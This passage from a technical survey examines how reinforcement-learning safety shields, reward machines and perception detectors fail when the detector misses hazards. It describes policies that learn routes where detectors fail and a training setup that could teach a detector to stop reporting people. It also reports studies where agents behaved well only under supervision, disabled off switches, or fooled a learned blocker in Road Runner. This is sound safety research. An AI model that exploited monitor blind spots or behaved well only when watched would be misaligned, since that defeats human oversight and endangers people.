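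The paper gives its noise levels as "sensor confidence" of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, explains that these figures are posterior probabilities that a detection is correct, chosen because raw accuracy means little without the prior. If the 2026 experiments use the same scheme, as their description suggests, a coffee sensor with a confidence of 0.8 and a prior of 2/108 has a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%. It misses about one coffee machine in 200, but a fifth of its detections are false alarms. The experiments are therefore a demanding test of Prob-IRM, but mainly of how it handles false alarms.

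The main experiments also added noise only to the sensors for the first things the agent had to find. In the office, the sensor for decorations, the only thing the agent had to avoid, was perfect. Policies in these tests therefore had almost no missed detections of forbidden events to exploit.

In one test, all three sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, and Prob-IRM beat the handcrafted machine. False alarms for coffee and for the office slowly raised the belief that the task was finished, and the software ends an episode once that belief reaches 0.5. The learned machine happened to let this belief grow more slowly. In the 2024 version, runs with all sensors noisy and a posterior of 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours, and 0.75 was a soft limit for reliable use.

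The second test replaced the artificial sensors with linear classifiers, which Parac and colleagues trained on 1,000 episodes of random behaviour. The classifiers' average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and only 0.59 for decorations, which the agent must avoid. Prob-IRM and the handcrafted machine both settled at mediocre performance, with Prob-IRM slightly behind. The agent observes its position in the grid, so a classifier that is wrong about a cell is presumably wrong on every visit, and a policy could learn where these mistakes occur. Parac and colleagues report the agents' returns but not the number of undetected collisions, so this experiment can't show whether any agent learned where the mistakes were.

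At the highest noise level, agents handled sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and did very badly at five, because error-free records of a success become exponentially rarer as the sequence gets longer. Inducing the machine took 27% of the running time on average in the hardest office task, and 75% in the worst case.

Parac and colleagues discuss three other limits:

- The belief update counts repeated looks as fresh evidence, as it did in Gold Mining, although they say that this had minimal practical impact in their experiments.
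- The learned machine can leave out a necessary condition. If the robot can reach the office only through the coffee room, a machine that asks only for the office fits every record.
- The learner can, in theory, switch back and forth forever between two machines that each explain half the data. This is unlikely in practice, because each switch needs exponentially more episodes than the last.

The second limit matters most for prohibitions. A learned rule can fit everything in the log and still omit a condition that someone cared about.

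### Training the detector before the policy

Prob-IRM takes its sensors as given, whereas in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* Li and colleagues first train a labelling function L̂ on labelled episodes and then use it to compute the policy's rewards. In effect, the agent trains on the problem ⟨environment, reward machine, L̂⟩, but the engineers want it to solve ⟨environment, reward machine, L*⟩, where L* is the true labelling function.

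An episode earns the same return in both problems if L̂ is right at every step of it. The two expected returns of a policy can therefore differ by at most

(largest possible difference between two returns) × (probability that the policy meets at least one label error in an episode).

This bound follows directly from the set-up. Long tasks require very low error rates. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% per step gives about a 10% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. Like the on-policy miss rate, this probability depends on which states the policy visits, so accuracy on the labelled episodes does not guarantee that it will be low.

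Li and colleagues present it as a strength that their agents learn behaviour that never occurs in the labelled data. This clearly helps with tasks, because nobody has to demonstrate every new combination. But training can also take a policy into situations where nobody has checked the labels. If the task is to reach a red triangle, a labelling error there usually shows up as an unfinished task when someone scores the policy with true labels. If the rule is to avoid triangles and the detector misses one, the policy still finishes the task but breaks the rule.

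There is little evidence of actual exploitation. The large gap between predicted and true return on the robot arm tasks occurred with the comparison method, which doesn't use separate predicates. This is plausibly because a classifier for one simple predicate gets far more relevant examples than a classifier for a complete task. None of the results shows a policy learning to keep a predicate's detector from triggering, and the experiments weren't designed to provoke that.

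### Which meanings a reward can teach

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, use no labelled episodes. They give their agent the task as a formal machine, for example "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", but don't specify what a pickaxe looks like. The agent has to learn this from the rewards.

A neural network called the grounder turns each observation into a probability p_t[i] for every symbol i. The software then passes these probabilities through the machine:

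q_t = Σ_i p_t[i] · (q_{t−1} M_i), and r_t = q_t M_r.

Here q_t is the belief over machine states, M_i is the transition matrix for symbol i, and M_r maps machine states to rewards. Every operation is differentiable, so backpropagating the error between predicted and actual rewards can correct the grounder. Rounds of this training alternate with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the policy takes the observation and q_t as input.

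This works only if the reward is informative. If the agent is rewarded only for finishing, the grounder learns nothing from a failed episode, and learns from a successful one only that the last thing the agent touched was a pickaxe, lava or a door. Umili and colleagues therefore use rewards that rise as the agent gets closer to finishing. In two small game-like worlds, one with coordinates as observations and one with images, their agents performed almost as well as agents given the symbols from the start, and much better than a recurrent network without the machine.

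Even perfect data can leave the meanings of symbols ambiguous. Umili and colleagues look for what they call unremovable reasoning shortcuts, which are ways of swapping or merging symbols that produce the same rewards for every possible sequence of events. With five symbols (pickaxe, lava, door, gem and empty cell), there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible reassignments. For the any-order task above, one can count by hand how many preserve the rewards. There are 6 ways to assign labels among the three items the agent has to visit, because their order doesn't matter. Gem and empty cell never affect the reward, so each can take either of those two labels, which gives 4 combinations. In total, 6 × 4 = 24 reassignments preserve the rewards, and only one of them is correct.

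Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that counts the surviving readings for any such task. The average, including the correct reading, was 27.3 for tasks that consisted only of visits and 6 for tasks that also forbade some items. They consider these numbers low compared with 3,125. The extra readings are harmless when training a policy on the same task, since every surviving reading predicts the right reward, but they become a problem when an engineer reuses the symbols. If the grounder has swapped lava and door, a new rule against touching lava keeps the agent away from doors instead of lava.

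Adding tasks rules out more readings. If the agent must also visit the pickaxe, the door and the lava in that order, only 4 of the 24 readings remain, and a further task that forbids the gem leaves only the correct one. This may partly explain why joint training across tasks helps. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) trains a neural reward machine's grounder on many tasks at once and reports that this reduces the problem of sparse rewards.

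Suppose supervisors watch the warehouse robot for a month and impose the true penalty whenever it speeds near a person. A grounder could learn *person* from these penalties, but only from moments when the robot was driving fast. When the robot drives slowly, the reward is the same with or without a person, so any output from the grounder is consistent with it. Once the policy learns to slow down near people, it stops producing the data that would teach the grounder more about them.

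After the month is over, the software might compute the penalty from the grounder's own output and keep training both the grounder and the policy. A grounder that never reports a person would then predict no penalties, and the software would apply none. The predicted and computed rewards would match, so the grounder would get no signal to correct its error. Neural reward machines avoid this only because the environment supplies the true reward.

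In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) remove the reward as well, and infer the machine and the labelling function from an agent's behaviour alone. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. For a world with |S| places and a machine of at most u states, they prove that histories of length |S| · u² contain all the evidence there is. That is 900 steps for 100 places and at most three machine states.

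The method recovers one of many machines that can explain the same behaviour. The names of the labels are also arbitrary, so the method fixes the first one by convention to remove some duplicates. It cannot recover a distinction that never changes what the agent does. For example, if a robot speeds through the dim aisle whether or not anyone is there, its behaviour gives no evidence of a rule about people in that aisle, even if the robot's designers wrote one.

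### Withholding labels from a trained agent

A label can also fail to arrive. Nodari (2023) presents *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* as the first security analysis of agents that use reward machines. He interfered with the labels received by agents that had already learned to act optimally, as they carried out tasks in three environments they could only partly observe. Some tests disturbed labels at random, and others withheld labels for chosen events or transitions of the machine. Parac and colleagues, who include Nodari, later summarised the outcome as a significant loss of performance, because wrong labels made agents skip necessary subtasks or pursue the wrong goal.

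A missing label hurts such an agent. If the label for coffee never arrives, the machine stays in the state "no coffee yet" and the robot keeps looking for coffee it already has. An outsider causes the miss, the policy doesn't change in response, and the return falls, which anyone monitoring it will notice.

By contrast, a policy that seeks misses produces them through its choice of route, keeps adapting, and increases its measured return. A test that withholds labels and records the lost return would therefore rate the robot in the dim aisle well, because a missing *person* label does not lower its return.

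Training for robustness might even make matters worse. A natural way to prepare an agent for missing labels is to drop some at random during training. In the earlier example of two aisles and a detour, with a penalty of 3, suppose engineers drop 30% of the detector's *person* labels before they reach the reward machine.

| Route | Value without dropped labels | Value with 30% dropped |
|---|---|---|
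| Detour | 8 | 8 |
| Fast through the lit aisle | 7.06 | 7.94 |
| Fast through the dim aisle | 8.2 | 8.74 |

The advantage of the dim aisle over the detour grows from 0.2 to 0.74, and the penalty needed to deter the robot from using it rises from 3.33 to 4.76. Calculating the penalty first, and then dropping labels only from the policy's input, avoids both increases. The robot still practises with missing labels, but the values of the three routes return to what they were without dropped labels. The dim aisle is still 0.2 ahead of the detour because the detector's own misses still affect the penalty.

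## What passes a shield when its detector misses

A penalty lowers the warehouse robot's reward after it has driven fast past a person, whereas a shield removes fast driving from its available actions beforehand. The classical shield comes with a proof, so we can identify the exact step in the proof that fails when the detector is faulty.

### The classical guarantee, step by step

Alshiekh and colleagues treat shielding as a game in which the environment picks the next label and the system picks the next action. They build the shield as follows:

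1. A safety automaton reads pairs of labels and actions, and moves to an error state when a pair breaks the rule.
2. A second automaton, the abstraction, reads the same pairs. It moves to its own error state when the environment does something that the engineers' coarse model excludes.
3. The two automata together form the game. The system wins if the safety automaton never reaches its error state, or if the abstraction reaches its own first.
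4. A standard algorithm computes the winning region W, the set of game states from which the system can always win, whatever labels follow.
5. In game state g with label l, the shield permits every action a for which the next game state δ(g, l, a) lies in W.

For the water tank described earlier, this game has 602 states.

If the environment fits the abstraction, then for any run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … that the environment, learner and shield can produce together, the sequence (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁), … satisfies the safety specification, where f is the observer function. The proof takes f as given, with no step that compares f(s) with the facts in s.

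When the detector misses a worker and outputs *clear*, driving fast leads to a state in W. The pair (*clear*, *fast*) satisfies the rule and every step of the proof remains valid, but the real pair, (*person*, *fast*), breaks the rule.

A shield can also fail when a miss ends. Suppose a robot needs one step to slow down, and its detector has three labels, *clear*, *far* and *near*. If the abstraction allowed people to appear nearby without warning, the shield would have to block fast driving everywhere. The engineers therefore specify that *far* always comes before *near*. Now the detector misses a worker who is far away and detects them only when they are near. The labels jump from *clear* to *near*, which the abstraction excludes. The game therefore counts as won, and the shield permits every action from then on, including staying at full speed.

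Alshiekh and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its abstraction. They do not discuss detectors. An engineer could add a fallback that stops the robot whenever an impossible sequence of labels arrives, but this would not help if the camera never picks up a worker.

### Verified exploration from camera images

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, include a detector in their guarantee. Their method checks each action during training and replaces an unsafe one with a safe action chosen at random. The theorem prover KeYmaera X produces the check from equations of motion. An object detector supplies the positions of obstacles, and they trained it on synthetic images made from one picture of each object and one background.

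The safety theorem assumes that the detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position, and that the engineers know the maximum number of such objects. It also assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and always has a safe action available, and that the models of the environment and the agent's behaviour cover everything that happens.

The error bound ε works as a safety margin. If the detector places an obstacle 5 metres away and ε is 0.2 metres, the robot must be able to stop within 4.8 metres. This handles imprecise positions well, but it doesn't protect a person the detector misses, because there is no reported position to add a margin to. Assuming that errors stay within ε therefore means assuming that the detector misses nothing. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions about the vision system weak, which seems fair for their test images but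 not for a dim warehouse aisle.

They compared the method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, in four simple environments.

| Environment | Violations in training, PPO | Violations, with the check | Return, PPO | Return, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs, avoid Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow a car at a set distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
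| Collect messes, then reach a goal | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The last environment is the most informative because hitting an obstacle there creates new messes that the agent can collect for reward. The agent could therefore gain from a gap in the check, yet it committed no violations throughout training. This is good evidence that a sufficiently accurate detector leaves little to exploit. However, the scenes were so plain that Hunt and colleagues could cut their detector's network down to its first block of layers.

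By a second theorem, if a learning algorithm converges to the best policy in an ordinary environment, it converges to the best safe policy with the check in place. This safety result depends on the detector meeting its assumption. If the detector misses people in the dim aisle, the check also permits unsafe actions there. The algorithm then converges to the best policy the check permits, which may well speed through the dim aisle.

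### Reweighting actions by their probability of being safe

A classical shield requires a yes or no for each predicate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses probabilities from the detector instead, and combines them with the safety rules in ProbLog, a logic language for uncertain facts. In one example, the detector gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a probability of 0.9 that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

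If the policy π picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), its overall chance of acting safely is

P_π(safe|s) = Σ_a P(safe|s, a) · π(a|s).

The shield replaces π with a policy π⁺ that favours safer actions:

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s, a) / P_π(safe|s).

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy π⁺ is always at least as safe as the unshielded policy π. But they calculate safety from the program's probabilities, and the detector's errors carry over into those probabilities. If the detector reports a person in an empty aisle and misses the person in the other, the shield could steer the robot towards the person.

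The policy can also get past this kind of shield when the detector works. Suppose a robot can drive fast or slowly, and its detector gives a probability q that a person is nearby. Slow driving is always safe and fast driving is safe with probability 1 − q, so the shield multiplies the odds of fast driving by 1 − q and blocks it completely only when q = 1. With q = 0.9, a base policy that picks *fast* 80% of the time does so 29% of the time after shielding. If training pushes the base policy to 99.9%, the shielded policy still drives fast 99% of the time.

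Yang and colleagues recognise that training through the shield can still encourage unsafe actions that earn a high reward. They therefore add a safety loss,

L_safe = −log P_{π⁺}(safe|s),

which is zero when the shielded policy is certain to act safely. A coefficient α sets its weight relative to the reward.

One of their experiments fits the odds calculation closely. In Stars, a grid game, an agent collects stars and must not step into fires. Without the safety loss, agents with perfect sensors committed no violations, because the shield blocks any move into a fire detected with certainty. With noisy sensors, the violation score rose to 0.29, compared with 0.90 for the unshielded agent, and the return rose from 0.66 to 0.95. A shield that rounded the same noisy readings to yes or no still scored 0.00, so the sensors probably missed few fires outright and the extra violations probably came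 through the reweighting. Adding the safety loss reduced the score to 0.01.

### What the noisy-sensor results show

Yang and colleagues compared their complete method with a shield that rounds every reading to 0 or 1 and rejects unsafe actions. Rounding turns a 40% probability of fire into "no fire", much as the Naive tracker rounded away the red light. The table gives normalised counts of real violations during training, with each row on its own scale.

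| Task | No shield | Rounding shield, perfect sensors | Rounding shield, noisy sensors | Probabilistic shield, perfect sensors | Probabilistic shield, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random movement errors | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pac-Man, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
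| Car racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Car racing, curvier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield matches or beats the rounding shield in almost every comparison. Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding harms safety even with accurate sensors, but their figures give little support for that. In most tasks, the rounding shield does about as badly with perfect sensors as with noisy ones, so noise can't explain most of the difference. They attribute its poor results in car racing to inertia, because the sensors detect grass beside the car but don't measure the car's speed.

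The noise was also mild, as the sensor networks were over 99% accurate on 100 validation examples, though that is too few to rule out a small blind spot. Yang and colleagues generated the training images at random and do not report the on-policy miss rate, so the experiments don't show whether any policy moved towards states where the sensors failed.

### Lowering the safety loss by changing the detector

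The ProbLog program is differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in any probability would affect the loss. Training can use this information to adjust both the policy network and the detector. Yang and colleagues mention this as an advantage, but adjusting the detector this way does not necessarily make it more accurate.

The robot's base policy picks *fast* 80% of the time, a person is actually nearby, and only the detector's output q changes.

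| Detector's probability of a person, q | Shielded probability of driving fast | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The safety loss is zero when q, the detector's probability that someone is there, is either 1 or 0. At 1 the shield forces the robot to slow down, and at 0 driving fast counts as safe. In this example, training on the safety loss alone would push q up if it starts above about 0.7 and down if it starts below. When driving faster earns more reward, the reward pushes q only down, because a lower q makes the shielded policy drive faster. The combined training could therefore teach the detector not to report people, and the robot wouldn't need to look for a dim aisle.

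Yang and colleagues trained the sensor networks first and froze them during reinforcement learning, so their results contain no evidence about what happens when the detector is trained along with the policy. Freezing the detector prevents reinforcement learning from changing it, but the policy still influences which states the detector evaluates.

### Shielding a whole manoeuvre

A probabilistic shield usually checks only the next step or the next few. In one Pac-Man test, checking three steps ahead instead of one cut the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57. But adding a fourth step increased the size of the compiled program from 8,246 to 373,676, and a single evaluation took 27 seconds.

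Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this cost by shielding options. An option is a behaviour that lasts for several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. Its safety is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps:

P(safe|s, o) = E[ Π_t P(safe|s_t, a_t) ].

A learned model called a safety critic estimates this number from experience, and the shield then reweights options as it did single actions. In LogiCity, a simulated city, Ascari and colleagues tested both shields on a map where the agent sometimes had to repeat its previous move, so braking late could fail. The option shield had 75% fewer violations than the step-by-step shield when the critic was trained alongside the policy, and 98% fewer when the critic was trained beforehand.

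These are large improvements, but Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. The critic learns from the shield's safety probabilities and never from recorded violations, so if a detector misses a person, the critic learns that the option was safe. For example, a policy might choose between driving fast through a lit aisle and through a dim one, with a person in each. If the detector gives yes-or-no answers and misses 2% of people in the lit aisle and 40% in the dim one, the critic will value the options at 0.02 and 0.40. Even before the policy has learned anything, the shield then gives the dim aisle twenty times the weight of the lit one. It would still favour a detour with a value of 1, unless the reward made the base policy strongly prefer driving fast.

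### Which learning algorithms adapt to being blocked

Blocking an action can create the same incentive as a penalty. Suppose the shield slows the robot whenever it detects a person, and each slowdown reduces the robot's reward by 3. The rewards are then the same as in the earlier example with a penalty of 3, and the robot again earns more by taking the dim aisle than the detour. The harm is smaller, because the shield still slows the robot on 60% of its trips through the dim aisle, whereas a penalty slows it on none.

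Whether a policy learns to act on this incentive depends partly on the algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the standard model of a decision problem. It gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. A shield, a human supervisor or a damaged motor can change this probability.

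They distinguish two ways learning may respond. An *adversarial state incentive* favours policies that lead to states with fewer restrictions, for example by hiding from oversight. An *adversarial policy incentive* favours policies that avoid triggering the restriction in the current step, for example by appearing harmless to a supervisor who inspects the policy. The dim aisle is an example of the state incentive.

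The algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of the next state:

- Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the supervisor would allow it. It ignores modifications.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and also ignores them.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out. It adapts to future modifications but ignores the current one, so it has only the state incentive.
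- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with a high total reward. They have both incentives.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four in three small environments. In the first, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. In the second environment, the agent can disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In the third, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random.

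| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | Yes | No |

In the first environment, all 100 training runs gave these results. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor looked. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because those agents exploit the flaw openly and the supervisor notices. Ignoring modifications also has a drawback, since in the whisky example the same algorithms fail to avoid damaging their own ability to act.

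A Q-learning robot of this kind would value both aisles as if nothing slowed it down, so it would have no reason to prefer the dim one. This holds only if the software records the action the robot carried out. If the software instead records the request to drive fast and credits it with the reward for driving slowly, Q-learning treats the slowdown as a property of the aisle and adapts to it. One of the two reward schemes that Alshiekh and colleagues propose for replaced actions credits the requested action in this way. Hunt and colleagues' check has a similar structure because they wrap it around the environment, outside the agent.

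The proof for Q-learning also requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. A perfect shield prevents this, because it never lets the robot drive fast next to a person. Q-learning's estimates of what would have happened are then untested, and the theorem does not cover them.

### An agent that got past a learned blocker

A game-playing experiment comes closest to showing a policy that learned to exploit a gap in a shield. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person block catastrophic actions, then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to take over. In the Atari game Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life, which agents without oversight learn to do on purpose because it raises their score.

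With an early version of the Blocker, the death rate stayed very low at first, but after 16 million frames it rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker still stopped the usual trick, but the agent had found another version, in which it moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues write that this position, which looks different from others on the screen, presumably fooled the classifier. An even earlier Blocker had failed similarly, with different positions.

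The death rate had also spiked a few times earlier in training, but the reward fell during those spikes, so Saunders and colleagues treat them as ordinary failures of the Blocker rather than as the score trick.

The agent's late behaviour fits detection avoidance well, because the Blocker appears to have stayed the same while the policy changed, and the new trick worked where the Blocker failed. However, nobody reports testing the classifier separately on the corner position, and its training labels contained mistakes, so the Blocker may have been trained to treat some deadly moves as safe. Even with these gaps, the agent's route is almost as worrying for anyone who relies on such a filter. The experiment is from 2017 and involves one game, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens with current detectors.

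### Policies that depend on their shield

A policy may also break more rules after shielded training simply because it never learned to keep them. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play two-player Snake, in which a snake must avoid colliding with itself or its opponent. Their shield calculated the risk of a collision in the next few moves and blocked actions whose risk was above a threshold.

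Some agents also received a penalty of 100 for each action the shield blocked, so they could learn which actions were unsafe without taking them. The table shows results for an agent whose reward encouraged it to cut off its opponent, with 1,000 games in each condition.

| Training | Wins with the shield removed | Wins with the shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
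| Same shield, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 50%, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the training method made little difference. With it off, the agents trained with a shield won fewer games and collided more often than the agent trained without one. The penalties helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that they were harder to learn from than a penalty for the collision itself, because they were given for actions that might lead to a collision some moves later.

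The extra collisions appeared only after the researchers removed the shield, and the agents' missing experience is enough to explain them. These agents had not learned to evade the shield. It used the exact positions of both snakes, so there was no detector to exploit, and no agent collided in the final games with the shield on. Evasion would cause real violations while the shield was on, as in Road Runner.

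A policy's dependence on its shield still matters when the detector can fail, because the shield does not act during a miss. Suppose a robot in the lit aisle always tries to drive fast past workers and relies on the shield to slow it. With a 2% miss rate, it will speed past a worker on 20 of every 1,000 trips. With the same shield and detector, a robot that has learned to slow down by itself nine times out of ten would speed past a worker on only 2 of every 1,000 trips, provided its failures to slow down are unrelated to the detector's misses.

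## Shields that allow for perception error

Researchers have also built shields that treat the detector's output as evidence instead of fact. These shields work out which true states are possible given that output, and permit an action only if it is safe enough across those states. Deciding which states are still possible is hard when the detector has just reported an empty aisle. The robot can still speed past people if the shield rules out too many states, and it can't drive at all if the shield rules out too few.

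### Keeping every state that could be true

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that keeps track of every state the observations so far do not rule out. This set is called the belief support because it contains the states to which a belief gives a probability above zero. To compute it, the software needs a list of the states, the transitions each action can cause, and the observations each state can produce, but no probabilities.

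Suppose the support is B, and the robot takes action a and then observes z. The new support B′ contains every state that the robot could have reached by taking a in some state in B and that could have produced z. A support is *winning* if some policy that starts from it never enters a forbidden state and reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield permits a only if B′ is winning for every observation z that could follow.

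Ignoring probabilities loses nothing here, because the safety requirement is absolute. If a policy has zero chance of entering a forbidden state from one belief, it has zero chance from every belief with the same support. Every policy that obeys the shield therefore avoids the forbidden states, provided the model includes every transition that can happen. Extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. To guarantee that the agent also reaches its goal, the model has to include exactly the transitions that can happen, and the policy has to keep trying every permitted action.

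Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six small grid worlds. In 5,000 training episodes, an unshielded agent broke the safety rule 3,153 times on average, and a shielded agent never did. Switching the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations, but phasing it out led to only 27. Computing such a shield takes exponential time in the worst case, though in these worlds it took a few minutes at most.

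This kind of shield can also give a policy a reason to gather information. In one of the grid worlds, an agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The agent sees only nearby cells but can spend a step scanning the whole grid. Carr and colleagues illustrate a game in which the agent scanned after the shield had blocked two directions because the other robot might have been there. A scan shrinks the support, which can make blocked moves available again. A warehouse robot under such a shield would gain nothing by turning its camera towards the shelves, because seeing less would enlarge the support and block more actions.

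Engineers have to specify which detector errors these shields treat as possible. If their model excludes misses, a report of "clear" removes *person* from the support, and the robot can speed past a worker the camera has missed. If the model allows misses, "clear" never removes *person*, so the shield forbids fast driving in every aisle where a person could be, whether the detector misses 40% of people or one in a million. The robot can then drive fast only if other evidence, such as a locked gate, rules out a person.

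### Requiring safety for a whole predicted set

The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) usually treats fewer states as possible. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a model's single best guess with a set of guesses. Conformal prediction needs a calibration set of labelled images that the network did not see in training. The shield also needs a model of how actions change the state, and an existing shield Δ for an agent that knows the true state.

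1. For each calibration image, the software records the probability that the network gave to the true state.
2. It sets a cutoff that a share of about 1 − α of these probabilities reach, with a small correction for the size of the calibration set.
3. For each new image o, the predicted set C(o) contains every state whose probability reaches the cutoff.
4. The shield permits only the actions that Δ permits in every state of that set, which is the intersection of Δ(s) over all s in C(o).

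The method guarantees *coverage*, meaning that the predicted set contains the true state with at least the chosen probability:

P(s ∈ C(o)) ≥ 1 − α,

for a new pair of image and state from the same distribution as the calibration set.

The ready-made shield Δ permits an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most λ, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. If perception is perfect and the shield never blocks every action, the total risk over n′ steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n′. Scarbro and colleagues have no such bound for imperfect perception. They wanted to show at least that each permitted action has a risk of at most λ with probability 1 − α. They claim this "local safety" in the abstract but leave the proof to future work, because their calibration images do not come from the states that the shielded agent visits.

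An advantage of the method is that it doesn't require a model of how a state produces an image. The number of possible predicted sets doubles with each additional state, but the software needs to compute the permitted actions only for the sets that come up. However, the shield may permit no action at all during operation. For example, an aircraft that might be at either edge of a taxiway cannot safely turn left or right. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck, and let the designer decide whether the system should halt, take another picture or call a person.

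Their case study uses a small wheeled robot to simulate an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. They took 5,500 images with the robot at random positions and set aside 825 of them (15%) for calibration. The network had to tell apart 15 states, each combining one of five ranges of distance from the line with one of three ranges of heading. The aircraft failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far. As they raised the coverage level from 95% to 99.5%, the aircraft became less likely to fail but more likely to get stuck.

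Scarbro and Mangal later repeated the test with the same network and a controller trained by reinforcement learning, over 20 steps:

| Coverage level | Failed | Stuck | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 99.5% | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

A rough calculation suggests why 95% coverage is too low. If errors at different steps were independent, 64% of 20-step runs would include at least one image whose predicted set left out the true state. With 99.5% coverage, the figure would be 9.5%. Actual failure rates can differ from these figures, because not every such error causes a failure and failures have other causes too.

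### A coverage of 95% that falls to zero

Conformal coverage assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new example are equally probable in any order. Examples drawn independently from one distribution meet this condition. A policy that chooses where the robot goes can break exchangeability, even if the camera and the network stay the same.

For example, suppose the predicted set contains the true state in 100% of images from lit aisles and in 0% of images from dim ones. On a calibration set with 95% lit images and 5% dim ones, the average is

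0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%.

This figure is correct for any robot that divides its time between the aisles in the same way. Coverage is 50% for a robot that spends half its time in dim aisles and zero for one that always takes the dim aisle. When a worker is standing in a dim aisle, the predicted set contains only states with nobody nearby, so the shield permits fast driving.

Like the on-policy miss rate, the coverage under a policy π is a weighted average:

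Coverage(π) = Σ_s d_π(s) · c(s),

where d_π(s) is the share of the images that come from state s under that policy, and c(s) is the coverage in that state. Control-based shift changes the weights d_π, possibly towards states where c(s) is low because the shield interferes less there.

The average can be misleading even if the policy never changes. If only 5% of the images show a person, a network that always outputs "nobody" also has 95% coverage, although it misses every person.

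Scarbro and Mangal note that conformal methods can still be used under control-based shift, since some versions correct for it. One correction weights each calibration image by how often similar images occur under the new policy, relative to how often they occur in the calibration set. If 5% of the calibration images are dim and the robot now always takes the dim aisle, the dim images get a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and the lit ones a weight of 0. In a calibration set of 825 images, only about 41 still count, and 41 images can support a coverage level of at most 41/42, or 97.6%. If the engineers ask for 99.5%, every predicted set has to contain every state, so the robot can take only actions that are safe in every state. This keeps the robot safe, but only if someone notices the new route and recomputes the weights.

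Recalibrating can also change the policy again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. When a robot changes its path, a pedestrian reacts, so the old safety margin no longer fits, and the new margin changes the path again. The paper combines repeated policy updates with a version of conformal prediction built to withstand the resulting shift. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly and give conditions under which the process converges.

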